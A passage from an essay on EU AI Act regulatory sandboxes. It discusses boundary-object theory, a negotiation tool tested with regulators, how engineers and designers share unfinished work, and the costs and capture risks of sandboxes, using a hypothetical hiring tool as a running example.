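Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, apply Lee's idea to the AI Act. They treat the AI system and the law as the two boundary objects in a sandbox. An engineer sees the system as something to build and a legal requirement as a specification, while an official sees the system as something to assess and the requirement as an obligation to enforce. The test results, dashboards and reports that pass between them are the negotiating artifacts.

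Their example is a small company that develops recruitment software, which the Act classes as high-risk. The Act requires such software to be robust and to have human oversight, but the detailed technical standards aren't ready, so the company has to choose its own tests. The authority responds to its choices, the company revises them, and after several rounds they may reach a provisional answer about how much robustness is enough.

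The invented hiring tool, with its equal error rates but unequal selection rates, could go through the same process, since the Act sets no number for acceptable bias. In a sandbox, the tool's engineer could show an official the whole table of results, and the official could say which comparison mattered most while the company still had time to change the tool. The next company with the same problem could learn about their decision from the exit report, if it had access.

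Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is useful because it gives companies and officials a reason to work out what a rule should mean in practice. If standards fix exact thresholds too early, companies may treat meeting them as a formality, and new technology may soon make them obsolete. They add that this does not justify deliberately vague rules, and that legal certainty should remain the long-term aim.

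The argument is persuasive for a company inside a sandbox, which can ask an official what a rule means, but a company outside faces the same uncertainty and has nobody to negotiate with. The paper is also a conceptual analysis, not a study of a working sandbox, and it acknowledges that researchers still have to determine how well these concepts apply to regulation. Sandboxes fit one of Star's conditions better than most AI documents do, because the company and the authority have a joint task.

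### A tool for negotiating

Three of the same researchers helped design software for this kind of negotiation. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company would use it. The company first fills in a form about its system's purpose, users and sector, then matches the legal requirements to things it can measure and picks suitable tests from a catalog. For the hiring tool, a requirement about bias might lead to a test that compares error rates between groups. The results appear on a dashboard where engineers, outside experts and officials can comment. The software also keeps a tamper-proof log of changes and generates a report at the end.

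The team showed the tool to potential users in three rounds:

| Round | What the team showed | Audience | What the team learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The concept, before any software existed | 10 people at a technology conference | Only technical people really understood it, and regulators needed a simpler way to see results |
| 2 | A working demonstrator | 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included national authorities | It was still too technical; some systems need only a checklist, and some companies can't classify their own system |
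| 3 | An open-source prototype with checklists and a form for describing the system | 30 people in a group session and 40 in one-to-one discussions | Technical and non-technical people both liked it |

Landa-Oregi and colleagues concluded that companies and regulators have plenty of information but lack a shared understanding of it, so supplying more documents won't be enough. The first round supports this in a small way, because a team trying to connect the two professions still produced something only one of them could follow.

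There is much less evidence that the final version works. People at a demonstration can say whether they like a tool, but they don't have to use it to make a difficult decision. The team gathered reactions through discussions and its own notes, and confidentiality agreements prevent it from publishing quotations. Nobody has yet evaluated the tool with users in a live sandbox, and the researchers leave that for future work.

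Even a well-chosen test can't determine what result is good enough. Landa-Oregi and colleagues give the example of an object-detection system that is 99 percent accurate. That accuracy may be fine for a security camera that sends alerts, but it would be unacceptable for detecting pedestrians from a self-driving car.

The percentage also doesn't show which mistakes the system makes. Suppose a test uses 10,000 images, and 100 of them show a pedestrian. Software that never detected anybody would be right about the other 9,900 images and score 99 percent. An official can ask how many of the 100 pedestrians the software found without understanding how it works, but somebody has to realize that this is the question to ask.

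### Sharing unfinished work

Research inside companies gives some support to the idea that people should show each other unfinished work. In ordinary software development, designers write a specification based on what users need, and engineers build to it without having to know much about the designers' research. For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organizations and found that this division works badly for AI. One engineer reacted to a detailed design document by saying "This is garbage." One reason the division works badly is that it is hard to specify in advance how a model will behave.

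Some teams worked around the problem with what Subramonyam and colleagues call "leaky abstractions," improvised documents and prototypes that expose details one profession would normally keep to itself. Engineers gave designers spreadsheets of raw model outputs, and designers gave engineers storyboards and videos of user tests. In one project, a designer asked for software that could recognize ten facial expressions. The engineers found that their rough prototype recognized three of the ten poorly but recognized two others well, so they could offer the designer a swap.

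*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* also describes something closer to a sandbox. Before collecting data, engineers meet with the company's legal team to explain what data they want and why. They discuss whether the engineers need all of it and whether they could get the same information in a way that better protects privacy.

These findings come from people's own accounts of their work, and the study didn't compare the products of teams that did and didn't share details. Teammates also have the same employer and generally want the product to succeed. Showing a colleague a messy spreadsheet might embarrass an engineer, but showing it to an official could start an investigation. The Act's protection from fines should make companies more willing to be open, though they may still worry about lawsuits and trade secrets.

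### The costs

Sandboxes take a lot of time. According to Landa-Oregi and colleagues, experts have to set up the tests separately for each use, often by finding them in many sources and combining them by hand. Officials in some countries have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI. Marcelin cites a World Bank report warning that the extra administration and lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of financial sandboxes.

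All this work reaches only a few companies. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes an EU pilot project with room for up to 90 use cases between October 2025 and June 2026. Even a full pilot would have covered a tiny share of the AI systems on sale in Europe, and the companies that volunteer for supervision are probably not the ones regulators most need to worry about. Other companies can still learn from guidelines like Spain's, and authorities must also report what they learn, with recommendations for changing the Act where relevant.

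Marcelin warns that companies may choose countries with less strict sandboxes. Article 58 could make this more tempting, because it calls for participation to have the same legal effect throughout the EU. Common standards would help. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that member states agreed on December 4 to shared principles for all kinds of sandboxes, but these are only recommendations.

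Regulators may also grow too close to the companies they supervise. An official who has spent months helping improve a product may find it hard to conclude that it is unsafe. The company will also usually know more about the technology than the regulator does. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn that groups with more resources can steer the interpretation of a law toward what is practical or easy to sell, at the expense of people's rights.

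An authority would do better to have different staff inspect the product later, and to let outsiders question what it agreed with the company, than to keep its officials away from companies. Without that contact, officials would have little chance to acquire the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans describe. Article 58 encourages authorities to involve researchers, testing centers and standards bodies, among others, but it doesn't mention the people a system affects. An applicant rejected by the hiring tool might therefore have no say in what counted as fair, and could read the exit report only if the company and the authority chose to publish it.
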